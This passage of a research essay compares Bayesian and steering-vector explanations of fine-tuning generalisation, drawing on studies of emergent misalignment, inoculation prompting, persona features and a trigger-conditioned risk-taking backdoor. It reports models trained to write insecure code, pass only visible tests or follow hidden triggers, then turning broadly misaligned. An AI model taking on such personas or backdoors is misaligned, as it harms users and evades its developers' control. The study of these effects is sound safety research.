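This fits the Bayesian account rather well. An author who is malicious about everything would not have written the helpful answers, so even a modest number of them should rule that author out. An author who is malicious only about code would have written both parts of the data. In a similar experiment, 20% of the training recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. GPT-4o fine-tuned on these recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and never when the user was bored on a road trip.

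When Dubiński and colleagues offered to grant the model a single wish, its rate of misaligned answers sometimes fell as the share of insecure code in its training data rose. They trained six models at each of three key shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap. This result fits less well with the idea that a single belief about malice controls the answers, because more evidence of malice should not make them less malicious.

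### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, apply this kind of reasoning to AI assistants in general. They distinguish the network from the Assistant, the character whose side of a conversation the network predicts. Their persona selection model makes four claims:

1. Pretraining teaches the network a distribution over personas, including hypotheses about what the Assistant is like.
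2. Later training updates this distribution. Training on an input x and an output y gives more weight to hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer x with y, and less to hypotheses that predict the opposite.
3. The result is a posterior distribution over Assistant personas, which the text of a particular conversation can narrow further.
4. The traits of the Assistant persona largely determine how the AI system behaves.

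The first three claims restate the mixture formula in words, with z as the Assistant's character. They give the direction of each update but not its size, so they are the weakest version of the Bayesian claim.

Much of the evidence concerns how models generalise. In one case that Marks and colleagues cite, researchers trained a model to answer like the good Terminator of the second film. Given a prompt that set the year to 1984, when the first film takes place, the model behaved like the evil Terminator instead. It had apparently identified the character from the training examples, and the year then determined which version it played. In another case, a model trained only on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German responded in German when told to be Pangolin. It had no German replies to copy, so the statements must have worked as evidence about the character.

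The network may build the Assistant partly from human characters in pretraining text. This would explain why Claude models sometimes refer to "our ancestors" when discussing human biology, and why one that ran a vending machine business told a customer it was wearing a navy blue blazer. Studies of activations also find that fine-tuned models reuse internal representations of character traits from pretraining. Neither the replies nor the activation studies establish that training changes the weight of each persona according to Bayes' rule.

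Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their model is. They consider the stricter view that fine-tuning amounts to conditioning the pretrained model on the training examples, but judge it somewhat too strong for the evidence. One of their experiments illustrates the problem. They wrote a message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tends to prefer and one it tends to avoid, and stopped just before the result. Claude continued the user's message with the result that led to the preferred task 88% of the time, and with the other result 1% of the time. Over many variants of the message, the pretrained model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

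A coin flip doesn't depend on the Assistant's character, so a change in p(z | D) alone should not have changed this prediction. Marks and colleagues suggest one possible explanation, that the Assistant's traits leak into everything the network generates. If so, training would have changed the mixture's components as well as their weights.

The same training data can lead a network to adopt different personas. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Both fit every training example, but only the first involves a dishonest character and so gives a reason to expect lies on other subjects.

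### Inoculation prompting

If a prompt affects what a reply is evidence for, developers could edit the prompts in bad training data and leave the replies unchanged. Two groups tested this in 2025 under the name inoculation prompting. They edited the training prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour, then removed that instruction for testing.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weights model, on answers to maths problems written in capitalised Spanish. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both to write in Spanish and to use capitals. When the training prompts included an instruction to respond in Spanish, the model answered new questions in capitalised English 75% of the time. When the instruction was to use capitals, it answered in uncapitalised Spanish 96% of the time, even though every training reply had both traits. The 75% figure fell to 35% when the test prompt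 left out the words "Be concise".

The same group then added the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1, including the insecure code. Models trained with this prompt very rarely gave misaligned answers in testing. A prompt about writing code with subtle errors also worked, but a nearly identical prompt that didn't mention errors did not.

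However, the inoculated models still wrote insecure code without the prompt. If the prompt had fully explained the code away, training would not have taught them to do this. Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt acts on the broad misalignment and not the narrow habit.

Their best evidence for a Bayesian reading comes from a two-stage experiment. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when the system prompt named it Alice and in Spanish when it was named Bob. They then trained it further on German answers only. When the prompts in this second stage named Alice, the model still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they described a generic helpful assistant instead, German spread to Bob as well. German also spread to Bob when the prompts named Alice but the first stage was skipped. So the same training data had different effects depending on whether the model had already learned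 to associate Alice with German. A version that used capital letters instead of German gave a weaker and less consistent result.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), also in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether the instructions that best elicit a behaviour before training also best prevent a model from learning it. They used four settings:

| Unwanted behaviour in the training data | Model | Correlation between eliciting and preventing |
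|---|---|---|
| Code written only to pass the visible test | Mixtral Instruct | 0.57 |
| Agreeing with a user's solution to a maths problem | Gemma 2B Instruct | 0.57 |
| Rating restaurant reviews higher if they mention ambiance | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.90 |
| Abusive replies to Reddit posts | Qwen 2 7B base | 0.69 |

Explaining away predicts a positive correlation, since an instruction that reliably produces the behaviour is a good explanation for it. A simpler mechanism, which requires no belief about an author, also predicts one. An instruction that makes a reply more probable lowers the loss on it, so gradient descent tends to change the weights less. Tan and colleagues favour this mechanism, which they describe as making the data less surprising.

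Explaining away depends on the ratio of the reply's likelihoods under different authors, while surprise depends on the reply's overall probability. Some results don't fit either mechanism well. Wichers and colleagues also trained the Qwen 2 base model on code that only passes the visible test. None of their instructions elicited such code before training, yet including them in training reduced it afterwards. The instructions may still have made such code more likely, but by too little for it to appear in samples. In the maths setting, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" made the instruction much less effective, though the two mean almost the same.

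The results on owls are harder to explain as inference about an author. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write lists of random numbers with a system prompt that gave it a love of owls. A model fine-tuned on about 30,000 of these lists named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from 10%. Stating a love of owls in the training prompts prevented the increase, as explaining away would predict. But stating a hatred of owls also prevented it, and stating a love of birds in general did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the training mainly makes the word "owl" more salient.

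### How inoculated behaviour returns

In preliminary experiments on coding and Reddit replies, Wichers and colleagues found that inoculation may work less well with more training steps. They suggest that training gradually overrides the model's initial understanding of the instruction. The same thing would happen if the instruction explained away most of the evidence in each example and the remainder added up over training.

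The behaviour can also return without more training. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated models against three datasets: the insecure code, answers in the persona of Hitler, and obvious lies. The models behaved well on standard questions but became misaligned when the test prompt contained the inoculation instruction. Some prompts of a similar form had the same effect, even harmless ones and ones with the opposite meaning. The problem was smaller but still present when they trained a model on its own replies or included written reasoning in the training data.

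A Bayesian reasoner could reach part of this result. If every bad reply comes with a certain instruction, an assistant that misbehaves only after that instruction fits the data perfectly. But an instruction with the opposite meaning should not trigger the same behaviour. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports a similar result with a new token that marks a conversation as quarantined. Prompts that negate the token often still elicit misaligned behaviour, although the strength of the effect varies widely between training runs. Whether the model misbehaves seems to depend more on the token itself than on what the sentence means.

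Inoculation can also suppress things developers want to keep. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares methods on a sports dataset, measuring leakage of the unwanted trait on a scale from 0 to 1. For a Qwen model, ordinary inoculation reduced leakage from 0.887 to 0.285, but the retention score also fell, from 89.7% to 19.3%. Variants of the method avoided most of this loss. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) finds that it also matters which examples are inoculated. Average leakage rose at every tested rate of failing to inoculate examples with the unwanted trait, while wrongly inoculating clean ones made comparatively little difference.

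### Training models against what they know

A wrong answer is weak evidence of dishonesty if its author could have made a mistake, and much stronger evidence if the author knew the right answer. If fine-tuning works like inference about an author, the same false statement should affect models differently depending on what they know. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) came close to testing this in *Knowingly Wrong*, using false answers with harmless content about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports.

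Researchers had a model write wrong answers and then rewrite them three times, making them worse each time. Another model rated how wrong each answer was, and they sorted the answers into five levels. For a question about where to see the Eiffel Tower, the mildest wrong answer was Madrid, and the most extreme was that the tower floats in the Gulf of Mexico. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B separately on each level and tested it on unrelated questions about its goals and behaviour.

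For mathematics, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4% at the mildest level to over 60% at the most extreme. In all four domains, models became more misaligned when the original model had given the training answers less probability relative to the correct ones, with correlations above 0.8 in absolute value on the standard questions for emergent misalignment. The models mostly kept their general abilities, so broad damage is unlikely to explain the misalignment.

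This experiment doesn't separate the effect of what the model knew from the effect of how absurd the answers were. Someone who places the Eiffel Tower in the Gulf of Mexico is probably joking or trolling, whatever they know about Paris. A second experiment avoids much of this problem by keeping the false fact the same and changing how the data presents it. The researchers chose 12 facts that the original model clearly favoured over a false alternative. The answers in the "instructed-false" dataset simply assert the alternative, while those in the "immersive-false" dataset describe a world where it is true and its consequences there. The training data didn't include the instructions used to generate the answers.

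Models trained on either version stated the false fact, but the immersive version caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also used a probe to measure how strongly each fine-tuned model still represented the true fact. Among models trained on the instructed version, this measure correlated with misalignment at 0.96 on the standard questions and 0.77 on a second set.

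On the Bayesian account, the immersive answers are evidence for an honest author in a different world, while the bare assertions are better evidence for an author who says false things. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues instead attribute the misalignment to an inconsistency between what the model states and what it still represents as true. Their measurements don't decide between the two explanations. They measured the surviving belief after training, so it could be a result of the same process that caused the misalignment. The two datasets also differ enough in wording that a simple word-count classifier can tell them apart.

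Harmful content can't explain the difference. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset, and a GPT-4o judge flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged 76% to 99% of each dataset of openly harmful medical or financial advice. Persona vectors, which measure traits as directions in a model's activations, detected the falsehoods but did not distinguish the two versions.

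Villegas-Suarez and colleagues leave two tests of the Bayesian account to future work. The account predicts that training a model on false statements about events after its pretraining data ends should cause little misalignment, because the model has no contrary knowledge. It also predicts that adding a request for false answers to the training prompts should reduce misalignment. Their existing results come from Qwen and Gemma models, all fine-tuned with LoRA.

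### The reliability of the source

A Bayesian reasoner also has to judge how far to trust the training text. Suppose a document states one of two competing claims. If its source is right 95% of the time, the statement adds log(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 nats of evidence for that claim. If the source is right half the time, the statement adds no evidence. A model that has learned which sources are reliable should therefore learn more from them later.

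Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found an effect of this kind and called it implicit meta-learning. They gave famous people made-up names and marked each definition of a name with one of two random strings. In the first stage of fine-tuning, only the definitions marked with one of the strings agreed with the questions and answers in the data. In the second stage, the models trained only on new definitions. The models later made more use of those marked with the reliable string, although nothing in the second stage rewarded this.

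We would expect this behavior if the models weighted evidence by its source. But smaller training batches tended to strengthen the effect, and an exact Bayesian update would not depend on how researchers divide the same data into batches. The models may instead have learned parameters that make gradient descent more effective on text with the reliable string, without representing how reliable a source is.

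### Misalignment from harmless tastes

Insecure code and knowingly false answers both suggest an author with bad intentions. Tan and colleagues also found emergent misalignment after training on unpopular tastes in art, music and similar subjects. In their examples, the assistant admits to liking out-of-tune recorder solos and praises Soviet-era housing blocks. Some of the tastes were cruder, such as preferring the smell of sewage to that of roses. None of these tastes harms anyone, so the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that misalignment spreads because the training data is evidence of malice.

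Tan and colleagues reply that the model may still associate such answers with malign intent. They found that the prompt about a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced misalignment from this dataset too. This is weak support for their reply, because the prompt could make any strange answer less surprising. A control dataset of popular tastes caused no emergent misalignment, so learning to state preferences is not enough by itself to cause it.

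The persona selection model allows a broader reply, because Marks and colleagues list sarcasm and subversion, as well as malice, among the traits that insecure code could be evidence for. Someone who says they love bad recorder playing might also be sarcastic or trying to provoke, and would then probably give provocative answers to questions about AI and humanity. A judge that grades only the text of those answers could count them as misaligned.

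This reply risks the same circularity as choosing priors after seeing the results, since almost any dataset suggests some unpleasant author. Researchers could check it by using the original model to measure how probable each taste answer would be from a sincere eccentric, a troll and a malicious assistant. If the sincere eccentric were the best explanation and fine-tuning still produced malicious answers, the Bayesian account would be wrong about this dataset.

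## The rival explanation by a single learned direction

The Bayesian account requires a likelihood for every kind of author who might have written the training data, and nobody has measured those likelihoods. The direction account doesn't require them. Let h be the activation vector at some layer of the network. After fine-tuning, the layer outputs h + v instead of h, where v is the same for every prompt, or for every prompt that contains a certain code name. If later layers already use the direction of v to detect whether a text is about Paris, adding v changes the answers about language, food and distance together.

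LoRA allows this outcome but doesn't force it. A LoRA matrix of rank r adds this to a layer's output:

b₁(a₁·h) + b₂(a₂·h) + … + b_r(a_r·h)

Each b is a fixed direction, and each product a·h measures how strongly the activations match a learned pattern a. Each term is a steering vector whose strength depends on the input, as *Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) points out. With a rank of 64, the matrix could push in 64 directions under 64 conditions. According to the direction account, training uses only one of these directions, at a nearly constant strength.

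### Extracting a vector from a fine-tuned model

Wang and colleagues tested this claim on Gemma 3 12B with LoRA matrices of rank 64, using Locations, Functions and two tasks about risk. In the risky-choice task, the model learned to pick always the risky option or always the safe one in invented scenarios, where the options were not labelled as risky or safe. They then asked the model about its attitude to risk. In the backdoor task, the model learned to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, and they tested whether it could report having such a trigger.

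For risky choices, LoRA on one matrix in a single layer did as well as LoRA on every layer, at any layer from about 20 to 30. For the function 3x + 2, a model trained with LoRA on every layer showed almost no sign of having inferred the function, while LoRA on one matrix in an early or middle layer gave high accuracy.

Wang and colleagues then recorded what the single-layer LoRA matrix added to the activations at 40 tokens, 20 from a training example and 20 from an unrelated passage of naval history. They compared the 40 vectors in pairs using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Outside the backdoor task, the absolute value was almost always close to 1, so the matrix pushed the activations along nearly the same line in both texts.

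That is weaker than it sounds, because an absolute value treats opposite directions as equal, and cosine similarity ignores length. The matrix could still push hard on some tokens, weakly on others and in the opposite direction on a few. To check whether a constant vector is enough, the researchers averaged the added vectors into one, removed the LoRA matrix and added the average to the original model. On 3x + 2, the averaged vector worked about as well as LoRA in early layers, but its results varied more and it generalised less well.

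The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment without LoRA, which started with a random vector and trained only its entries on the same data. On risky choices, Locations and Functions, the trained vectors did as well as LoRA or better. A fixed vector can produce different answers to different questions only through what the later layers already do with it. The knowledge that links a city to its country or a function to its definition must therefore have been in Gemma before fine-tuning.

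For Locations and Functions, the researchers helped the vector by adding it only at the tokens of the code name, so there was no need to learn where to apply it. Each of their Locations datasets also has one fixed coded city, whereas Treutlein and colleagues trained each model on five. One constant vector can't represent Paris for one code name and Lagos for another. Explaining the original task this way therefore requires one vector per code name, which is close to saying that the model learned five new words.

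### Vectors that don't look like the concept

If training finds the model's existing concept of a function, the learned vector should resemble that concept. An obvious candidate for the concept is the average activations for a real name, such as "London" or "divide_by_four", minus those for the code name. Wang and colleagues found that adding this difference to early layers also works. But on Functions, the learned vectors had very low cosine similarity with it, and were no closer to the candidate for their own function than to those for other functions. Retraining with a different random seed also gave a vector with low similarity to the previous one.

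The vectors are also hard to interpret as words. Researchers can multiply a vector by the model's output matrix to see which tokens it makes more likely. For a model trained to avoid risk, the top ten tokens included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages, but also the unrelated word "clarinet". For the Tokyo vector, they included "teger" and "URI", and nothing recognisably Japanese.

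One possible explanation is that much of each vector has no effect. Suppose later layers detect the concept by computing w·h for some fixed w. Then only w·v matters, and the rest of v can be anything. If two learned vectors share a useful part of length 1 and each has an irrelevant part of length s in a random direction, their cosine similarity is about

1 / (1 + s²)

because random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. With s = 3 the similarity is only 0.1, although the two vectors do exactly the same thing. The training set-up makes such leftovers likely, since each vector started as random numbers with a length of 1 and the researchers used no weight decay, which would have shrunk the useless parts. This can't be the whole explanation if the trained vectors grew much longer than 1. In that case, Gemma would have to recognise the same function through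 several quite different directions.

Evidence from another model suggests that different vectors may still have similar effects. Nadaf compared three copies of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Fine-tuning had shifted their activations in nearly the same direction. The shifts scored 0.90 on an index of sharing, compared with 0.11 for random LoRA matrices of matched size. Nadaf measured these shifts across 24 layers, while Wang and colleagues compared the vectors they inserted at one layer. Nobody seems to have checked whether the Gemma vectors from different seeds produce the same shift in later layers.

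### A constant vector with a conditional effect

In the backdoor task, both LoRA and a trained vector taught Gemma to take risks when the trigger was present and to play safe otherwise, with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples. But neither trained model could report the backdoor, and both scored below the original model on questions about it. Because LoRA failed too, we can't tell from this result whether a single vector is too simple for this kind of inference.

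Surprisingly, the behaviour still depended on the trigger even though Wang and colleagues added the vector to the last token of every prompt, with or without a trigger. They suspect that the vector changes the last token's attention queries, which determine what information it gathers from earlier tokens. Without a trigger, the changed queries would have nothing to match, so the vector would have little effect. In a preliminary test, they restored the original model's attention queries at the last token in every layer, and the backdoor stopped working.

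A fixed vector can therefore produce a conditional rule rather than a fixed change in belief, as long as the original network has the components to carry out that rule.

### Self-description from one vector

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended the method to other cases in which a model describes behaviour it has learned. The behaviours were making risky choices, writing insecure code and playing Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get a person to say a target word without using it. The scores are the share of replies that a grader counted as correct self-descriptions.

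| Method | Risky choices | Insecure code | Game, word "ring" | Game, word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 LoRA on one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Vector extracted from the rank-1 LoRA | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Vector trained directly | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

One vector recovers most of the effect everywhere, though full LoRA keeps a small lead on the game, the most complicated of the three.

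Bozoukov and colleagues also conclude that each domain has its own representation. The vectors for risky choices and insecure code had cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19, and removing one domain's direction left the other's self-descriptions almost intact. Neither finding is very persuasive, because in the Gemma results even repeated runs on the same function gave dissimilar vectors. The transfer test is better evidence. Vectors from risky choices produced correct self-descriptions about code only 18–22% of the time, and vectors from code produced correct ones about risk only 10–11% of the time. If both datasets had taught the model "I am reckless", each vector should have worked in the other domain. On the Bayesian account, the latent variables here must be narrower than a general character trait.

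### Persona features and shared directions

Emergent misalignment shows the opposite pattern: fine-tuning on a narrow task changes answers on almost every subject. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They trained it on pretraining text, so its 2.1 million directions, called features, describe concepts that existed before fine-tuning.

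The researchers compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on wrong answers and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had grown most. They used each as a steering vector and kept the ten with the strongest control over misalignment. The strongest responds to toxic speech by morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Adding this "toxic persona" feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one.

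According to the OpenAI team's summary, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a comparable direction without an autoencoder. They subtracted a model's average activations on aligned replies from those on misaligned ones. Adding this vector made an aligned model misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them better aligned. Turner and colleagues (2025) caused emergent misalignment with only a rank-1 LoRA matrix on a single weight matrix. In models with 14 billion parameters, their training methods produced up to 40% misaligned answers with 99% coherence.

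The OpenAI results don't reduce to one direction, though. Several of the ten features concern sarcasm. Steering with the toxic persona feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase factual errors. Steering with a sarcasm feature did increase them. Models trained on obviously wrong advice activated sarcasm features, while those trained on subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. Still, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across a group of fine-tuned models and found that most of the variation lay along one shared dimension. A single direction therefore seems to be a good approximation, though it misses real differences between kinds of misalignment.

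Two of the OpenAI experiments are relevant to whether the persona feature acts like a belief. In one, the team kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. The toxic persona feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the measured misalignment rate was still zero. At first sight this resembles log-odds, which would rise before the probability became large enough to notice.

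But exact Bayesian updating could easily predict the reverse. In the previous section's invented example, a malicious author wrote insecure code 60% of the time and a helpful one 2% of the time. Each insecure answer then adds 3.40 nats in favour of malice, and each secure answer subtracts 0.90. If five of a hundred examples are insecure, the total is about −68 nats, which nearly rules out a malicious author. The toy model of gradient descent instead fits the proportion of examples that each component explains, so it would raise the malicious author's weight from 1% to about 5%. The OpenAI result looks more like the toy model's prediction, unless GPT-4o inferred an author who misbehaves only occasionally.

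The other experiment reversed the training by fine-tuning a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code. The model had become misaligned after training on the full 6,000 examples of insecure code, but 35 steps on fewer than 150 secure examples reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. With the same invented likelihoods, the 6,000 insecure examples provide 20,400 nats of evidence, and it would take almost 23,000 secure examples to cancel them. So the model had not been summing the evidence across examples. The result is more naturally described as a short move back along one direction.

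Some of this speed may be an artefact. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports equally quick realignment in its own experiments and attributes most of it to differences in reply length. It also finds only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment, which is a problem for any account that relies on a shared direction.

### Why the general solution wins

A model that learned only to give bad medical advice would fit the training data perfectly well, so the direction account has to explain why training tends to find the general direction instead. In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues argue that the general solution reaches a lower loss for a given norm (the length of the learned change) and is more stable under small disturbances. In Nadaf's summary of their view, broad misalignment is an easily reached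 solution.

A small example with invented numbers illustrates the norm argument. Let x be the distance the model has moved along a general direction, "give bad advice", and y the distance along a narrow one, "give bad advice about medicine". Each unit of x raises the log-odds of a bad medical answer by 2 nats, and each unit of y raises them by 0.75. If fitting the data requires raising the log-odds by 6 nats, the model must move 3 units along the general direction alone or 8 units along the narrow one alone.

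Gradient descent uses both directions. The loss depends only on 2x + 0.75y, so every step increases x and y in the ratio 2 to 0.75. The general direction then contributes 2 × 2 = 4 parts of the effect and the narrow one 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56 parts, which gives the general direction 88% of the total. Sensitivity counts twice because a more sensitive direction both gets larger steps and has more effect per unit of movement. Training on the medical data doesn't penalize this, since the loss never measures answers on other subjects. If the general direction affects those subjects as much as it affects medicine, the probability of a bad answer on them rises from 0.25% (log-odds of −6) to about 32%.

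The general direction may be more sensitive because pretraining text gives a network many uses for the idea of a bad adviser but few for the idea of an adviser who is bad only about medicine. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) offers some support from a synthetic dataset. Misalignment learned in one domain spread further to other domains on tasks that the aligned model had already learned well, possibly because well-learned tasks rely on computations that the domains share.

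A separate argument is based on stability, or flatness, which means that small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation* (2026) explains the old argument that stable solutions are simple because their weights can be written at low precision and so have a short description. It also repeats the known objection that rescaling a network's weights can change a solution's flatness arbitrarily without changing any output.

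Other experiments give more support to norm than to flatness. *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* (2026) studied grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training data and much later switches to a general rule. Penalising large weights selected the general rule. Training for flatness sped up a switch that was already going to happen but couldn't cause one alone. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that flatter solutions kept more general ability in fine-tuned language models, with a rank correlation of −0.71 between sharpness and an instruction-following score. That result comes from eight checkpoints and concerns what a model retains, not how broadly it generalises from new training.

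Nadaf also checked whether the loss was flat in any direction at the point where fine-tuning starts. He reasons that the strongest form of the Bayesian account predicts a direction along which the original loss hardly changes, because a model would be free to move along it. He found no such direction. The total curvature of the loss along the persona directions was about seven times that along random ones. This fits the norm argument quite well, since the loss is bound to curve steeply in a direction where small movements have large effects. It doesn't refute the claim about stability, which concerns the solution at the end of training.

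Standard training may miss narrow solutions that are just as good. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues searched for such solutions in Qwen and Phi-4 models by repeatedly raising and lowering the learning rate. They found no solution that was clearly less harmful at a similar or lower training loss, but they concede that they may not have reached any meaningfully different ones.

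### Steering as a change in the prior

To compare the direction account with the Bayesian one, we need to know how the length of a vector relates to a probability. Bigelow and colleagues provide a formula for this. They assume that a network represents a concept linearly, so that the log-odds of the concept rise in proportion to the amount of its direction in the activations. With m units of a steering vector and N examples in the prompt, the log-odds are

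log-odds = b + a × m + γ × N^(1−α)

Here b is the prior log-odds, a is the effect of one unit of steering, γ is the strength of each example, and α makes later examples count for less. The probability of the behaviour is the sigmoid of this sum, 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)), which produces an S-shaped curve. With invented values of b = −8, γ = 2 and α = 0.5, the probabilities are:

| Examples in the prompt | Steering against (a × m = −4) | No steering | Steering towards (a × m = +4) |
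|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 4 | below 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 36 | 0.50 | 0.98 | above 0.999 |

The effects of steering and of examples in the prompt add up in log-odds, so steering shifts the whole curve left or right without changing its basic shape. A small amount of steering can therefore have no visible effect with an empty prompt but greatly change the model's behaviour when the prompt contains four examples.

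Bigelow and colleagues built their steering vectors by taking the difference between average activations on contrasting prompts, and tested the formula on five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. Llama-3.1-8B produced the S-shaped curves both as the number of examples grew and as steering grew stronger. As noted earlier, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 on held-out steering strengths. The formula also predicted how many examples it takes to make the persona more likely than not, with a correlation of 0.97.

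The pattern breaks down under very strong steering. Steering usually works in only one or a few layers, and it had no clear effect in some models, such as Phi-4-mini. The formula also fits averages over many questions better than individual answers. The experiments all used prompts and steering while the weights stayed fixed. They show that a vector can act like a shift in log-odds, but they don't show that fine-tuning produces such a vector or gives it the right length.

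Calling the shift a change in the prior is partly a choice of words. A fixed amount of extra evidence would enter the sum in exactly the same way. This helps to connect the two accounts, because the posterior after fine-tuning is also the prior for whatever prompt comes next. If fine-tuning adds a vector and also follows Bayes' rule, its length must satisfy

a × m = log [p(D | z) / p(D | not z)]

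where D is the fine-tuning data. The backdoor vector is a warning against assuming that this always works, since its effect depended on the trigger and so wasn't a fixed shift at all.

### Does norm replace the prior or measure it?

The norm argument resembles an argument from a Bayesian prior. Fine-tuning easily reaches solutions close to the starting weights, much as a little evidence is enough to confirm a hypothesis with a high prior. The link is exact for a Gaussian prior centred on the starting weights, because each solution's log-probability then falls with the square of its distance from them.

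But that is a prior over weights, and the formula from Bigelow and colleagues separates it from the prior over z. With no examples in the prompt, the length needed to bring a concept to even odds is

m = −b / a

Suppose concept A has prior log-odds of −6 and a sensitivity of 2, while concept B has prior log-odds of −4 and a sensitivity of 0.5. The original model considers B about seven times as likely as A. Yet to reach even odds, A needs a vector of length 3 and B needs one of length 8. If the training data fit both equally well, Bayes' rule favours B, but gradient descent will probably favour A.

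So the norm measures the prior only among concepts with similar sensitivity. Mehri and Schütze found that ease of decoding predicts generalisation better than frequency does, which seems to favour sensitivity, though they didn't measure the model's prior probabilities. Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards, explaining 22–52% of the variance. The model's state before fine-tuning clearly matters, but their predictor doesn't separate b from a.

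The two quantities also differ in practice when developers supply the vector themselves. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes adding a persona vector during fine-tuning so that the model no longer has to shift along that direction to fit the data. A Bayesian would say that the vector has already raised the persona's probability, so the examples change it less. The direction account makes the same prediction because the gradient shrinks once the loss is low.

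### The deflationary reply

A simpler explanation leaves little for either account to explain. GPT-3.5 could already discuss x − 176 when it appeared in a prompt, so the network must already represent it. Before fine-tuning, an unfamiliar function name activates that representation only slightly, and by accident. Each training example strengthens the connection a little because doing so improves the prediction. After thousands of examples, the name activates the concept strongly enough for the model to write the definition, which it could already do when the concept was active. On this view, what looks like reasoning is a new link between a name and an existing concept, and involves no inference.

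I​t is a good account of transfer, and it fits the trained vectors on Gemma almost perfectly.

The deflationary reply doesn't predict which link will grow. A coded city has some accidental link to Istanbul as well as to Ankara, and the reply doesn't specify which will end up stronger, or after how many examples. Predicting this requires knowing how strong each link is at the start and how much it improves the model's predictions. In the toy model of gradient descent, those are the factors π_z and p(d | z)/p(d) − 1. A version of the reply that makes such predictions therefore contains something like a prior and something like a likelihood, combined by a rule that differs from Bayes' rule.

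### Mechanism and description

Much of the dispute is about whether to call the result of fine-tuning a posterior or a displacement, which doesn't change the predictions discussed here. Both accounts hold that the concept existed before fine-tuning, that training makes it more active, and that answers on many subjects change because they all depend on it. The low similarity between learned vectors doesn't distinguish the accounts either, if the vectors have the same effect on later layers.

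The two accounts make different predictions about the size of the shift. Under Bayes' rule, it should grow with the number of informative examples and depend on the concept's prior probability. On the direction account, it should grow until the loss is low and depend on sensitivity. The quick realignment of GPT-4o favours the direction account, subject to the reservation about reply length. The rise of the toxic persona feature at 5% bad data also favours it, if GPT-4o was judging a single, consistent author.

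The two accounts also differ in structure. A posterior can spread over many values of z and attach different values to different names or contexts. A single vector can do this only if the network or the researcher supplies the conditions. Conditional misalignment and the five coded cities both require such conditions. A direction account with many vectors, each with its own condition, could explain both, but it would lose most of the simplicity that made it attractive.

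## Shortcut features and failures to infer the latent variable

The Bayesian and direction accounts both assume that fine-tuning reaches a concept the model already has, such as Paris. On the shortcut account, fine-tuning may never reach that concept. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. An image classifier may recognise cows on grass but miss a cow on a beach, because it learned to rely on the background. Standard test images don't expose this, since they mostly show cows on grass too.

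### Shortcuts in the distance task

A model could lower its loss on Locations by memorising a table of distances from each code name to the 500 known cities. That table would have no entries for other cities, so memorisation can't explain the average error of only 283 km on far cities left out of training.

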